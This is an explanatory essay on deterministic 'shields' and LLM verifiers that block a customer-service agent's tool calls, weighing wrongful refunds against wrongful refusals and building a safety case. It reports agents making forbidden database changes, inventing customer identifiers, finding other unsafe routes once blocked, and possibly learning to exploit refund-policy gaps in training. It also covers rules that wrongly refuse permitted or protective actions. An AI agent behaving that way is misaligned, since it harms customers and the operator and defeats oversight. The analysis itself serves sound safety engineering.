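Suppose that in one month U pays 50 refunds that the usage policy forbids, and O refuses 300 that the policy allows. O is then cheaper only if a wrong refund costs more than 300/50 = 6 times as much as a wrong refusal. A wrong refund might cost $400, and a wrong refusal $20 in employee time to handle the complaint, which would make O cheaper. But if some refused customers stop buying from the company, that could raise the average cost of a wrong refusal to $100, and U would be cheaper.

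| Cost of a wrong refund | Cost of a wrong refusal | Ratio | Monthly cost of U | Monthly cost of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $20 | 20 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| $400 | $100 | 4 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

The formal policies are the same in both rows, but which one is cheaper changes. M has costs in both terms because it wrongly refuses some customers and wrongly pays others.

The same reasoning applies to a single ambiguous clause. Suppose the translator can't tell whether the condition about flown legs covers insured customers, and thinks it does with probability p. Allowing the refund has an expected cost of p × $400, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $20. Refusing is cheaper whenever p is above 20/420, or about 5%. If a wrongful refusal costs $100 instead, the threshold rises to 20%. So it can make sense to block a refund that the airline probably meant to allow. Asking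 the refund department costs less than either error, so this calculation is only for clauses that nobody can clarify.

### Which errors get noticed

Customers have more reason to report a wrongful refusal than an improper refund, and the agent's own records may not reveal the refund either. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed call even if the written policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so an operator who looked only for error messages would have missed them. That figure covers every kind of wrong final state, so some of these failures may be cases where the agent didn't make a change it should have made.

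Reddy and colleagues then put hand-written checks in front of the tools. These checks, which they call gates, are small shields without a proof. Four gates raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden change often ruins the task as well as breaking the policy. A correct refusal can therefore save money by preventing both the policy violation and the failed task.

Reddy and colleagues also compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those are in the reference solution. When they removed the baggage gate from a set of five, task success rose by three points. On the benchmark's shop tasks, a coding mistake in another gate blocked agents that had already corrected their calls, which largely explains a small fall in success there.

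Those over-restrictive errors were found because each refusal left a record that someone could check. An audit of blocked calls doesn't include the forbidden calls that the gates let through. To find those, the researchers would have had to search the allowed calls, which are far more numerous and look routine.

Under-restrictive errors therefore tend to last longer, and a fair comparison multiplies each monthly cost by the time to discovery. Suppose complaints expose O after a week, but U survives until the annual audit:

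| | Actions affected before discovery | Cost with a $20 refusal | Cost with a $100 refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, found after a week | about 75 refusals | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| U, found after a year | 600 refunds | $240,000 | $240,000 |

The break-even ratio has fallen from 6 to 75/600, or one eighth, so O is now cheaper unless a wrong refusal costs at least eight times as much as a wrong refund. The calculation assumes that U's monthly count stays at 50. That count would probably rise as customers found the mistake, which would increase O's advantage.

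These discovery times are invented, and an airline can change how quickly it finds each error. An improper refund produces no complaint but appears in the accounts, so an airline that matched refunds against departure records every week could find U about as fast as O. Over-restrictive errors can also last, because a customer who doesn't know the usage policy may believe an agent that cites it, and one who gives up without complaining leaves only a line in the shield's log.

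### When the refusal does the damage

The wrong refusals discussed so far were inconveniences, but refusing an action meant to prevent harm can allow that harm to happen. Suppose a customer reports that a thief has her password and asks the agent to revoke it. A rule requires confirmation through her registered email address, which the thief controls, before any change to the account. The translator left out the policy's exception for security emergencies, so the shield blocks the revocation while the thief spends her air miles. One such refusal could cost more than a month of U's improper refunds. An airline needs a separate cost ratio for each type of action, because a single ratio for the whole policy would treat a revocation like a refund.

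In some systems, neither blocking nor allowing an action is safe. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, stopping the pump risks a flood and running it risks an explosion. The rule "block when in doubt" doesn't help here unless someone has already decided which disaster is worse.

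Hospitals face a milder form of this problem, since a rule that keeps a nurse out of a patient's record protects privacy but may delay treatment. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that clinicians must be able to bypass access control in emergencies, when having information available matters more than privacy. It adds that the course of care is often too unpredictable for strict rules.

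### What hospital staff do with strict rules

Many hospitals have therefore built an override, known as break-the-glass access, into their record systems. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, a clinician may override the normal controls in a true emergency, but must give a reason. The system logs the access, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

In practice, staff can come to use the override routinely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used them too often and too widely for these to be real exceptions. The log was so large, and the recorded reasons so often preset or uninformative, that nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*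 cites figures from a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users did so. These figures are second-hand and approximate, but they also suggest that overrides were routine.

Staff may also bypass the system. Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, found that employees in two of four hospital trusts had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. A borrowed login is worse than a logged override because the log then shows the wrong person. The auditor also found that staff could access health records they did not need for their work, so strict login procedures had not produced tight control.

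Part of the explanation may be that people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 28 (7.3%) of 382 alerts a prescribing system had shown to doctors were clinically relevant. The sample came from 20 medicines whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, so the relevant share among all alerts was probably higher. Inconvenience also matters. According to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, queues at the cabinet can lead nurses to use the override more, which skips the pharmacist's check.

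The baggage gate shows how this could happen with a shield. An employee who approved every call it blocked would be right 40 times out of 42 and would soon stop checking. The two real violations would then go through with human approval. Over-restrictive errors can thus make the correct rules useless, and the formula omits this harm if it includes only the refusals themselves.

Pressure to stop the complaints can also lead to a bad repair. Suppose the airline learns that O blocks refunds to uninsured customers whose flights were cancelled, and an administrator hurriedly deletes the condition about insurance. This changes O from "not Flown and Insured" to "not Flown". The new formula allows every refund the usage policy allows, but it also allows one for any customer who booked months ago and has simply changed his mind. It is wrong in only one of the 16 combinations of facts, but that combination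 may be among the most common at a refund desk. The airline is also less likely to hear about this error, because customers have little reason to complain about refunds they weren't owed.

The hospital evidence applies only partly to shields. Emergencies are routine in hospitals and rare at a refund desk, and in the hospitals the people restrained by the rules could also override them. An agent doesn't get impatient and can't override its shield unless somebody gives it that ability. But its owner can get impatient and override the shield, and an owner who sees unfinished tasks every day has a reason to loosen the rules.

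Overrides can also help improve the rules. When clinicians gave informative reasons for an override, Rostad and Edsberg could use those reasons as starting points for requirements that would make the exception unnecessary. An airline could likewise treat each override as a report of a possible translation error and correct the rule it concerns.

### What happens after a correct refusal

Even when a refusal is correct, the agent must then find another way to finish the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tried to measure this burden on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They ran 2,970 conversations with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the plain version, the model called its tools directly. In the guarded version, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that had the policy's rules in its instructions and could reject a proposed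 action. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

This verifier is a language model, so it has none of a shield's guarantees. Sah and colleagues report that it intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. They counted a task as a safe success if the agent completed it while following three rules, which required it to check identity, get the customer's approval, and not invent identifiers such as customer numbers.

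| Model and tasks | Tasks completed, plain | Tasks completed, guarded | Safe successes, plain | Safe successes, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues cite this study as evidence that blocking unsafe actions leaves few tasks completed safely, because agents find other unsafe routes. They rate the evidence as very uncertain because it comes from a single unreplicated study. But in the table, safe successes were just as rare without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figure. The guarded agents also completed about as many tasks as the unguarded ones.

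The high interception rate is also hard to reconcile with the safety audit, which found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. The verifier probably missed many of the violations the audit counted. Sah and colleagues conclude that a verifier working from text has difficulty determining where an identifier came from, and they recommend a program that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call in the conversation. A shield could apply this rule if it kept a history of tool results. Checking identifiers against the company's records would not be enough, because in one conversation the agent invented a customer called John Doe and the lookup tool accepted him.

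They also stress that agents seldom recovered after a rejection. In most settings, 6% to 26% of conversations with a rejection for breaking a policy succeeded. But these agents seldom succeeded even without a rejection. Among all conversations with a verifier, the success rate was 21.3% with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% with only rejections, and 7.7% with both.

The clearest drawback was that the guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A deterministic shield would avoid most of this increase because it needs no model to reach a decision.

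The risk that an agent may get stuck does carry over. On one airline task, the agent that Reddy and colleagues tested kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. Explaining the refusal helped in the LEANGUARD trial, where task success was 72.7% without a shield, 68.9% with bare refusals, and 70.9% when the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint.

Sankar and colleagues also built a search for a slightly different call that the formal policy allows and that keeps the user's intent, such as spending 40 units when 70 would exceed the budget. Lean then checks a proof that the policy allows the new call. On recorded refusals, the search repaired 88 of the 252 caused by the values in the call, in a median time of 2 milliseconds, though the running shield does not use it yet. The proof inherits the formal policy's errors, and the search couldn't help a customer whom O wrongly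 refuses, because no change to the refund request would make her insured.

### Deny by default

Many translation errors make a shield over-restrictive or under-restrictive depending on how it treats actions that no rule mentions. LEANGUARD denies any call without a permit, so if the translator omits a tool entirely, the agent can't use it. The gates that Reddy and colleagues tested allow calls by default, so the same omission lets the agent use the tool without restriction.

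Deny by default thus turns forgotten permissions into refusals, which people tend to notice. It doesn't help with U, where a permit covers the improper refund, so the default never applies. It fails to catch a missing requirement or prohibition for the same reason. It also protects less if a developer writes one broad permit per tool and relies on separate requirements to narrow it, because forgetting any of those requirements then loosens the policy.

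Missing facts raise the same choice. If the shield can't read the departure records and treats "Flown" as false, "Not Flown" becomes true, and the missing record helps to authorise a refund. LEANGUARD avoids this by distinguishing a false fact from one it could not read, and refusing the call in the second case. Reddy and colleagues instead let the call go ahead if a gate's own code fails, to avoid new false refusals. Either choice can be right, depending on how the harm of wrongly allowing the action compares with the harm of wrongly blocking it.

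Denying by default can stop agents from doing legitimate work. In LEANGUARD's trial on DTap, agents without any permission to change data completed far fewer ordinary tasks. About 13% of the calls that the shield blocked under attack used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. Blocking those calls is prudent, but a developer who needs shell commands will have to write a permit for them, and a hasty permit may be too broad. A strict default can also block protective actions, as it did in the medical tasks when the shield refused to let the agent register patients.

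### Shields that keep the goal reachable

A shield that blocks everything satisfies every prohibition, so the specification must also state what must remain possible. Logicians call a requirement that nothing bad happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

The shield by Georgescu and colleagues accounts for both. Its specification consists of assumptions about how the environment behaves and guarantees that the system must meet, which may include goals it must reach repeatedly. As with the water tank, an algorithm finds the states from which the system can stay safe, but here it keeps only those from which the system can also still reach its goals. The shield keeps the system within these states, so the goals always remain reachable. It doesn't make the agent pursue them, so the agent could still never reach them.

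In the mine, the goal was that high water should always eventually clear. Using the algorithm, Georgescu and colleagues found that no controller could guarantee this, because methane might stay forever and the pump would never run. They had to assume that methane-free periods of two time steps keep recurring. A list of prohibitions would not have shown that this assumption was needed.

The same test could catch O before deployment if the airline's stated goals included a refund that O wrongly forbids. That goal would conflict with O, so the algorithm would find no solution, but the test would not catch U.

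Georgescu and colleagues also repair the specification while the system runs. A monitor detects events that break an assumption, such as methane and high water together. A learning program then weakens the assumptions to fit what has happened, and the algorithm checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they aren't, the program weakens the guarantees too. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane.

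In tests where the assumption failed, agents behind the repairing shield met the repaired guarantees every time, while a fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees never succeeded. A second test used a submarine game in which oxygen began to run out faster than the specification assumed. The repairing shield again succeeded every time, and a fixed one failed. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero and gave up some of the goals of reaching divers. Agents trained with two other methods also kept the submarine safe by playing very cautiously, but they scored less than half as many points.

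The perfect scores measure compliance with the weakened rules. Weakening the rules was reasonable in the mine because no controller could have obeyed both original rules at once. But the rules could also have been made consistent by allowing the pump to run despite methane when the water is high. Logic alone can't determine whether a flood or an explosion is worse, so somebody who knows how much harm each would do should approve such a repair.

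The method has a more basic limit when the policy is mistranslated. Repairs are triggered by unexpected events in the environment, and a refund that U wrongly allows is not unexpected. Georgescu and colleagues also prove that every repair leaves the guarantees the same or weaker. That suits a shield whose rules can no longer all be satisfied, but it means repairs can never restore the condition missing from U.

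## How a safety case should handle the risk of a wrong formal policy

Neither an enforcement proof nor an automatic repair will reveal U, so the airline must decide whether to deploy its agent while the formal policy may still be wrong. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957.

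### One claim split into four

Suppose the airline wants to claim that its agent will not take forbidden harmful actions. "Forbidden" has to cover everything the airline has good reason to forbid, because otherwise a gap in the usage policy could never count against the claim. The argument needs four supporting claims. The table lists the evidence for each and its main defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning.

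| Claim | Evidence | Main defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement: the shield enforces the formal policy | A machine-checked proof, confirmed by a second proof checker; replays of recorded decisions | The proof checker or compiler has a fault; the airline runs a different version from the one it proved |
| Translation: the formal policy allows nothing that the usage policy forbids | Case-by-case review by refund staff; back-translation; proofs of invariants; past improper refunds run through the rules | The translator dropped a condition or a clause; the English is ambiguous; the reviewers share the translator's misreading |
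| Coverage: the usage policy forbids every seriously harmful action | A systematic search for hazards; fraud and complaint records; attacks by an outside team | Nobody thought of the hazard; several permitted actions do harm together; criminals invent a new fraud |
| Inputs: the shield gets correct facts and intercepts every relevant action | Comparison of its facts with the source records; a list of every route to the payment system; attempts to bypass the gateway | Departure records arrive late; an old tool still pays refunds directly; the agent does the harm in its chat replies |

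The strictest current method for building such arguments is Assurance 2.0, by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they require the supporting claims at each step to entail the claim above them, because a step that only makes its conclusion likely may hide a safety flaw. The four claims meet that standard. If coverage holds, the usage policy forbids any seriously harmful action that the agent might propose. If translation holds, the formal policy forbids it too. If the inputs are right, the shield receives the action and the facts that make it forbidden, and if enforcement holds, the shield blocks it. If any of the claims is false, a harmful action may get through.

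The translation claim covers only errors that let the agent do something forbidden. A formal policy that is stricter than the usage policy has no such errors, so O would satisfy the claim. But a refusal can also do harm, as when a shield stops a customer from locking a thief out of her account. The airline therefore needs a separate argument that the agent can still take the actions the usage policy allows, especially protective ones.

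### What the proof is evidence for

The enforcement proof supports only the enforcement claim. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who helped create one of the early formal specification methods. He wrote that whether a specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

Assurance 2.0 includes a simple way to check how much a piece of evidence bears on a claim. One formula for this, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call Good's measure, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

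log [ P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false) ]

LEANGUARD's theorem holds for every formal policy in its rule language, so an airline using it would have the same proof whether it had installed the correct refund formula or U. Because the proof is equally likely in both cases, its log-likelihood ratio is 0, and it should not change the airline's confidence in the translation.

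A back-translation check gives some evidence of whether a rule was translated correctly, but how much depends on the type of error. Suppose a rule has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the check passes 87% of correct rules and 12% of wrong ones, roughly as claimcheck did on its Lean examples. A pass then lowers the chance that the rule is wrong from 10% to about 1.5%. But in the study of access-control rules, the checks missed three of the four real errors that dropped a condition. If the airline is worried about a dropped condition, and the check passes three quarters of such errors, a pass lowers the chance of one only from 10% to about 9%.

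Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what somebody measured from what the safety case needs. "Two employees reviewed the formal policy" is a measured claim, while the useful claim is that the formal policy allows nothing that the usage policy forbids. A signed review form establishes only the measured claim, so the step to the useful claim needs its own justification. For the airline, that justification has to cover what the employees compared, which cases they tried, and whether they could have recognised the error.

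Aviation gives some reason to put most of the effort into translation and coverage. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, the step that should establish that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control system, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

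The same record weakens the case for requiring a proof. Aircraft makers verify their systems mainly by code review, automated code analysis, and testing, with very little formal verification. These methods are slow and expensive, but they have apparently been enough, and a shield is much simpler than an autopilot. Other methods can therefore support the enforcement claim, though a proof may still be the cheapest.

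### Adding up the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby define the doubt in a claim as one minus the confidence in it, so it is somebody's estimate of the probability that the claim is false. The following figures are invented. Suppose that the airline's assessors put the doubt at 0.0001 for enforcement, 0.05 for translation, 0.02 for coverage and 0.01 for inputs. The probability that at least one of the four claims is false is then at most

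0.0001 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.0801

| Hypothetical change | Bound on total doubt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0801 |
| The proof becomes perfect, with no doubt about enforcement | 0.0800 |
| A better review halves the doubt about translation | 0.0551 |
| The airline has no proof, and testing leaves a doubt of 0.02 about enforcement | 0.1000 |

Once the airline has a good proof, further work on enforcement gains it very little. Removing the last doubt about the proof barely changes the bound, while halving the doubt about translation lowers it by about a third. The proof was still worth obtaining. If testing alone would have left a doubt of 0.02, the proof lowered the bound from 0.1000 to 0.0801, as the last row shows.

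Adding the doubts is safe however the claims are related. For any two claims A and B,

P(A or B is false) = P(A is false) + P(B is false) − P(both are false)

The last term can't be negative, so the sum of the doubts is never too low. It may be too high, because it double-counts the cases in which both claims fail. If every failure of the other claims coincided with a failure of translation, the total doubt would be only 0.05. It can't be lower, because the four claims together can't be more certain than the least certain of them.

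Multiplying confidences gives an exact answer only when the claims are independent. Here the product is 0.9999 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9216, so the total doubt is 0.0784. If one careless team wrote both the usage policy and the formal policy, the errors will tend to occur together and the true doubt will be lower. But if the airline has a fixed number of hours for review, time spent on the translation is taken from the search for hazards. One claim then tends to fail when the other holds, and multiplication understates the total doubt. When the doubts are this small, multiplying the confidences gives nearly the same result as adding the doubts. But for two claims that each have a doubt of 0.4, multiplication gives a total doubt of 0.64, while the true figure could be as high as 0.8.

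Adding the doubts gives the exact total only when two claims can never fail together. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby correctly present addition as the more conservative method, which applies even when the claims are correlated. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) instead write in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that both methods assume independence, and that the doubts add up exactly when the claims are independent. But by the equation above, two independent doubts of 0.5 give a total doubt of 0.75, while their sum is 1.

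### What 300 clean test cases can support

A figure such as 0.05 for translation can come partly from testing. Suppose the airline draws 300 requests at random from those that its usage policy forbids, runs them through the formal policy, and finds that it blocks every one. If the formal policy wrongly allowed 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The airline can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the formal policy wrongly allows no more than about 1% of forbidden requests. At that confidence level, the bound after n clean results is close to 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean results.

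The calculation has conditions that are easy to break:

- The cases must be independent. Three hundred variations on one booking count for little more than one case.
- They must be representative of the requests that the agent will receive. Last summer's requests may contain few storm cancellations.
- Somebody must judge each case correctly from the usage policy. A judge who shares the translator's misreading will record 300 clean results whatever the true error rate.
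- The cases must be ones that the usage policy forbids. If the airline samples 300 requests of every kind and only 5% are forbidden, it has tested about 15 forbidden requests, and the bound on the share wrongly allowed rises to about 18%.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound applies only to ordinary traffic. If 1 in 200 forbidden requests comes from a customer whom U would wrongly pay, there is about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) that 300 random cases include none of these customers and U passes. A customer looking for the gap doesn't choose requests at random, so the 1% bound doesn't limit how often he will succeed. For a rule that depends on only a few facts, testing every combination of them is much better than sampling, because it leaves an attacker no untested combination to find.

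Bloomfield and Rushby calculate in their 2024 paper on confidence that, with no other evidence, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. Aircraft need a critical failure rate no worse than about one per billion hours, so testing alone would take about a billion hours. Certification is possible because the developers already have good reason to believe that the system contains few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of this before testing starts, n hours without a failure make it likely that another 10n will pass without a critical failure.

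If careful review had already made the airline 95% confident in the translation, 300 clean cases would support a prediction of many more clean cases in a row.

### Whether the case should contain a confidence figure

Writers on assurance disagree about whether a safety case should end with a number. Some oppose it because a number suggests precision that the evidence can't provide. In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby cite the *Challenger* disaster in support of this view. Engineers had serious concerns about how a seal would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too optimistic. In support of using numbers, they cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently and a percentage would at least have exposed the disagreement.

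Bloomfield and Rushby's own position lies between the two and has changed. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that no single measurement can capture confidence. Their method first checks the logic and the evidence, then has people challenge the argument with defeaters, and only then allows probabilities. They used to calculate these by multiplying confidences or adding doubts. In 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use, because in a large argument both produce very low confidence in the top-level claim and largely ignore the argument's structure.

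Suppose the airline supports the translation claim with a back-translation and a separate review by refund staff. The old calculation treats each check as one more thing that has to be right, so the second check lowers the airline's confidence. It should raise it, provided the two checks don't miss the same errors. The new method treats supporting claims differently depending on why there are several of them. The simple sum is still a valid bound for the four claims here, because the argument needs all of them, but the airline shouldn't automatically extend it to every check that supports them.

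Barrett and colleagues applied the old calculations to part of a safety case about cyber misuse. That part argued that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. By either method, each of its seven components needed about 99.3% confidence for the overall confidence to reach 95%. They doubt that anybody could justify such figures for claims about future events, and a full safety case would need higher ones. The airline's hypothetical case misses the 95% target because that target allows a total doubt of 0.05, and translation alone uses all of it.

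Barrett and colleagues still found that working out numerical estimates improved the safety case. To make the estimates reproducible, they suggest the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts estimates a probability, and they propose using language models as the panel. This looks risky for the translation claim, since the models on the panel may share the misreading of the model that wrote the rules. They would then agree on too low a level of doubt, and repeating the exercise would produce the same error.

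Another alternative is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and others to record confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of all those identified, which is called a Baconian probability. An airline that had identified 12 defeaters and resolved 11 would write 11|12. This avoids invented decimals, but the score is the same whether the open defeater is a spelling mistake in a log message or the suspicion that insured customers can fly and still get their money back. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) instead has developers record how they dealt with each defeater and use those records when they assess confidence.

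In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more concerned with how developers produce a safety case than with its final figure. They object that safety cases for advanced AI mostly consist of an argument, made at release, that tests have found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. They accept qualitative arguments, think that many quantitative methods may struggle with such uncertain systems, and want a hazard log and a named person who accepts each remaining risk. They also recommend the British principle that a company should keep reducing a risk until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that standard, an airline that could remove most of the doubt about its translation with a week of staff time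 shouldn't leave it at 0.05 just because the total falls under some threshold.

These positions differ less than they seem to on how to handle a translation, since nobody in this debate proposes to accept a system because a calculation gives a high enough number. Barrett and colleagues explain that under Assurance 2.0, an uninvestigated defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim above that one, and makes any probability attached to those claims meaningless. So if nobody has settled whether the condition about flown legs applies to insured customers, the airline has to ask the refund department and can't just count the question as part of a 0.05 doubt.

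The numbers are still useful for deciding where to work next, even if they are imprecise. Whether the doubt about the translation is 0.01 or 0.2, it is at least a hundred times the 0.0001 that remains after the proof, so the next hour of effort should go to the translation. Using 0.0801 to justify deployment would require all four estimates to be good, and at least two are little better than guesses.

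### What the airline should write

A company might describe its product like this:

> Our refund agent is formally verified to comply with company policy.

The proof doesn't support that sentence. A defensible version gives the conditions, and keeps the evidence for the translation apart from the theorem:

> Version 3 of the shield blocks every refund that version 7 of the formal policy forbids, provided that the shield receives correct facts and every refund request passes through it. The head of refunds compared version 7 with the usage policy of 1 March. In tests on randomly chosen past requests, version 7 allowed 0 of 300 that the usage policy forbids and refused 6 of 300 that the usage policy allows.

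The second version gives the test errors by direction because an airline that knew only the accuracy figures couldn't tell which formula would cost it money and which would anger its customers. Over the 16 combinations of facts, U and M are both 56% accurate, but U's errors are all improper refunds, while M's also include refusals of legitimate ones. O is 81% accurate and allows no improper refunds.

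The safety case should also name who validated the translation. That person should be someone other than the translator, and should understand the rules well enough to be accountable for them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands them. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement that their understanding is sufficient, show that they can explain, predict and challenge the argument, and list what they don't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked through two scenarios on paper but haven't yet tried their tests on any decision-maker.

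One of those abilities, prediction, is easy to test at the airline. Somebody could give the head of refunds 20 unusual bookings and ask her what the shield will do with each. Every wrong prediction points either to a gap in her understanding or to an error in the formal policy.

People who built a system are also badly placed to find its faults. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism explicitly aimed at breaking the argument, first by the team, then by colleagues outside it, and finally by outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. For the translation claim, a useful challenger would be someone from the fraud department who gets the usage policy, access to a test agent, and a reward for every improper refund they obtain.

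### A safeguard that doesn't share the translation

Some doubt about the translation will remain, so the airline should have another control that would still work if the formal policy were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby call this defence in depth, and warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that developers can't simply assume that two separately built components will fail independently. A second shield running the same formal policy would protect against a crash of the first, but it would let through every improper refund that U allows. A second shield whose rules came from the same model and text would be only slightly better.

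Controls that don't rely on the translated rules are more promising. The payment system could send refunds only to the card that paid for the ticket, hold any refund above $1,000 for an employee, and stop all automatic refunds when the day's total exceeds a limit. A nightly job could compare refunds with departure records. None of these controls would determine whether a customer was entitled to a refund, but they would limit how much U could cost before somebody noticed it. The card restriction would also help with the policy gap that lets a thief collect a refund on his own gift card.

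The safety case should give each of these controls its own argument and defeaters. For instance, the nightly comparison uses the same departure records as the shield, so a faulty record could cause errors in both.

### When to reopen the case

A safety case describes one configuration on one date. Feakins and colleagues want developers to maintain the case from the start of development until they retire the system. For a shield, developers can list the likely changes in advance.

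| What changes | Claims to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The airline amends its usage policy | Translation, coverage | The formal policy may still follow the old text |
| Somebody edits the formal policy | Translation | The new rules need the same review as the old ones |
| The airline adds or alters a tool | Translation, coverage, inputs | The rules may miss the new tool, or the tool may bypass the shield |
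| A supplier updates the agent's model | Coverage, inputs | The new model may combine tools in ways that nobody considered |
| The shield's software or the proof checker changes | Enforcement | The proof may apply only to the old version |
| Staff find an improper refund or a wrongful refusal | Whichever claim failed | The incident is a defeater that testing missed |

Edits to the formal policy need the strictest control. If an administrator deletes a condition, a proof like LEANGUARD's will still be valid and nothing will flag the change, so the airline has to require a new review of the translation before any edit takes effect. Small changes to tools can also break a rule without warning. In the NOMOS trial, a prohibition had no effect because it checked an argument that the tools didn't have, and a developer who renames an argument could cause the same fault in a rule that used to work.

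Changing the model leaves the enforcement proof intact, because the shield treats whatever the agent proposes as untrusted, but it does undermine evidence about how the agent behaves. If the old model read the usage policy in its instructions and almost never proposed an improper refund, U may have done little damage, and a new model that is more eager to please could expose U within days. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers sometimes update models without notice, so a system's owner can't count on keeping the configuration it assessed. The airline should use a fixed model version if its supplier offers one, and otherwise rerun its tests on a schedule.

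If the company trains the agent with the shield in place, the safety case has to start before deployment. An agent learning by trial and error may discover that refunds to insured customers always succeed and earn high satisfaction scores, and it will then propose more of them. Some developers have begun to extend their safeguards into training for broader reasons. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early signs that a coming model might have critical cyber capabilities, had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The policy translation behind a shield used in training has to be checked before the first run, because correcting the rules afterwards won't remove habits the agent learned under the wrong ones.
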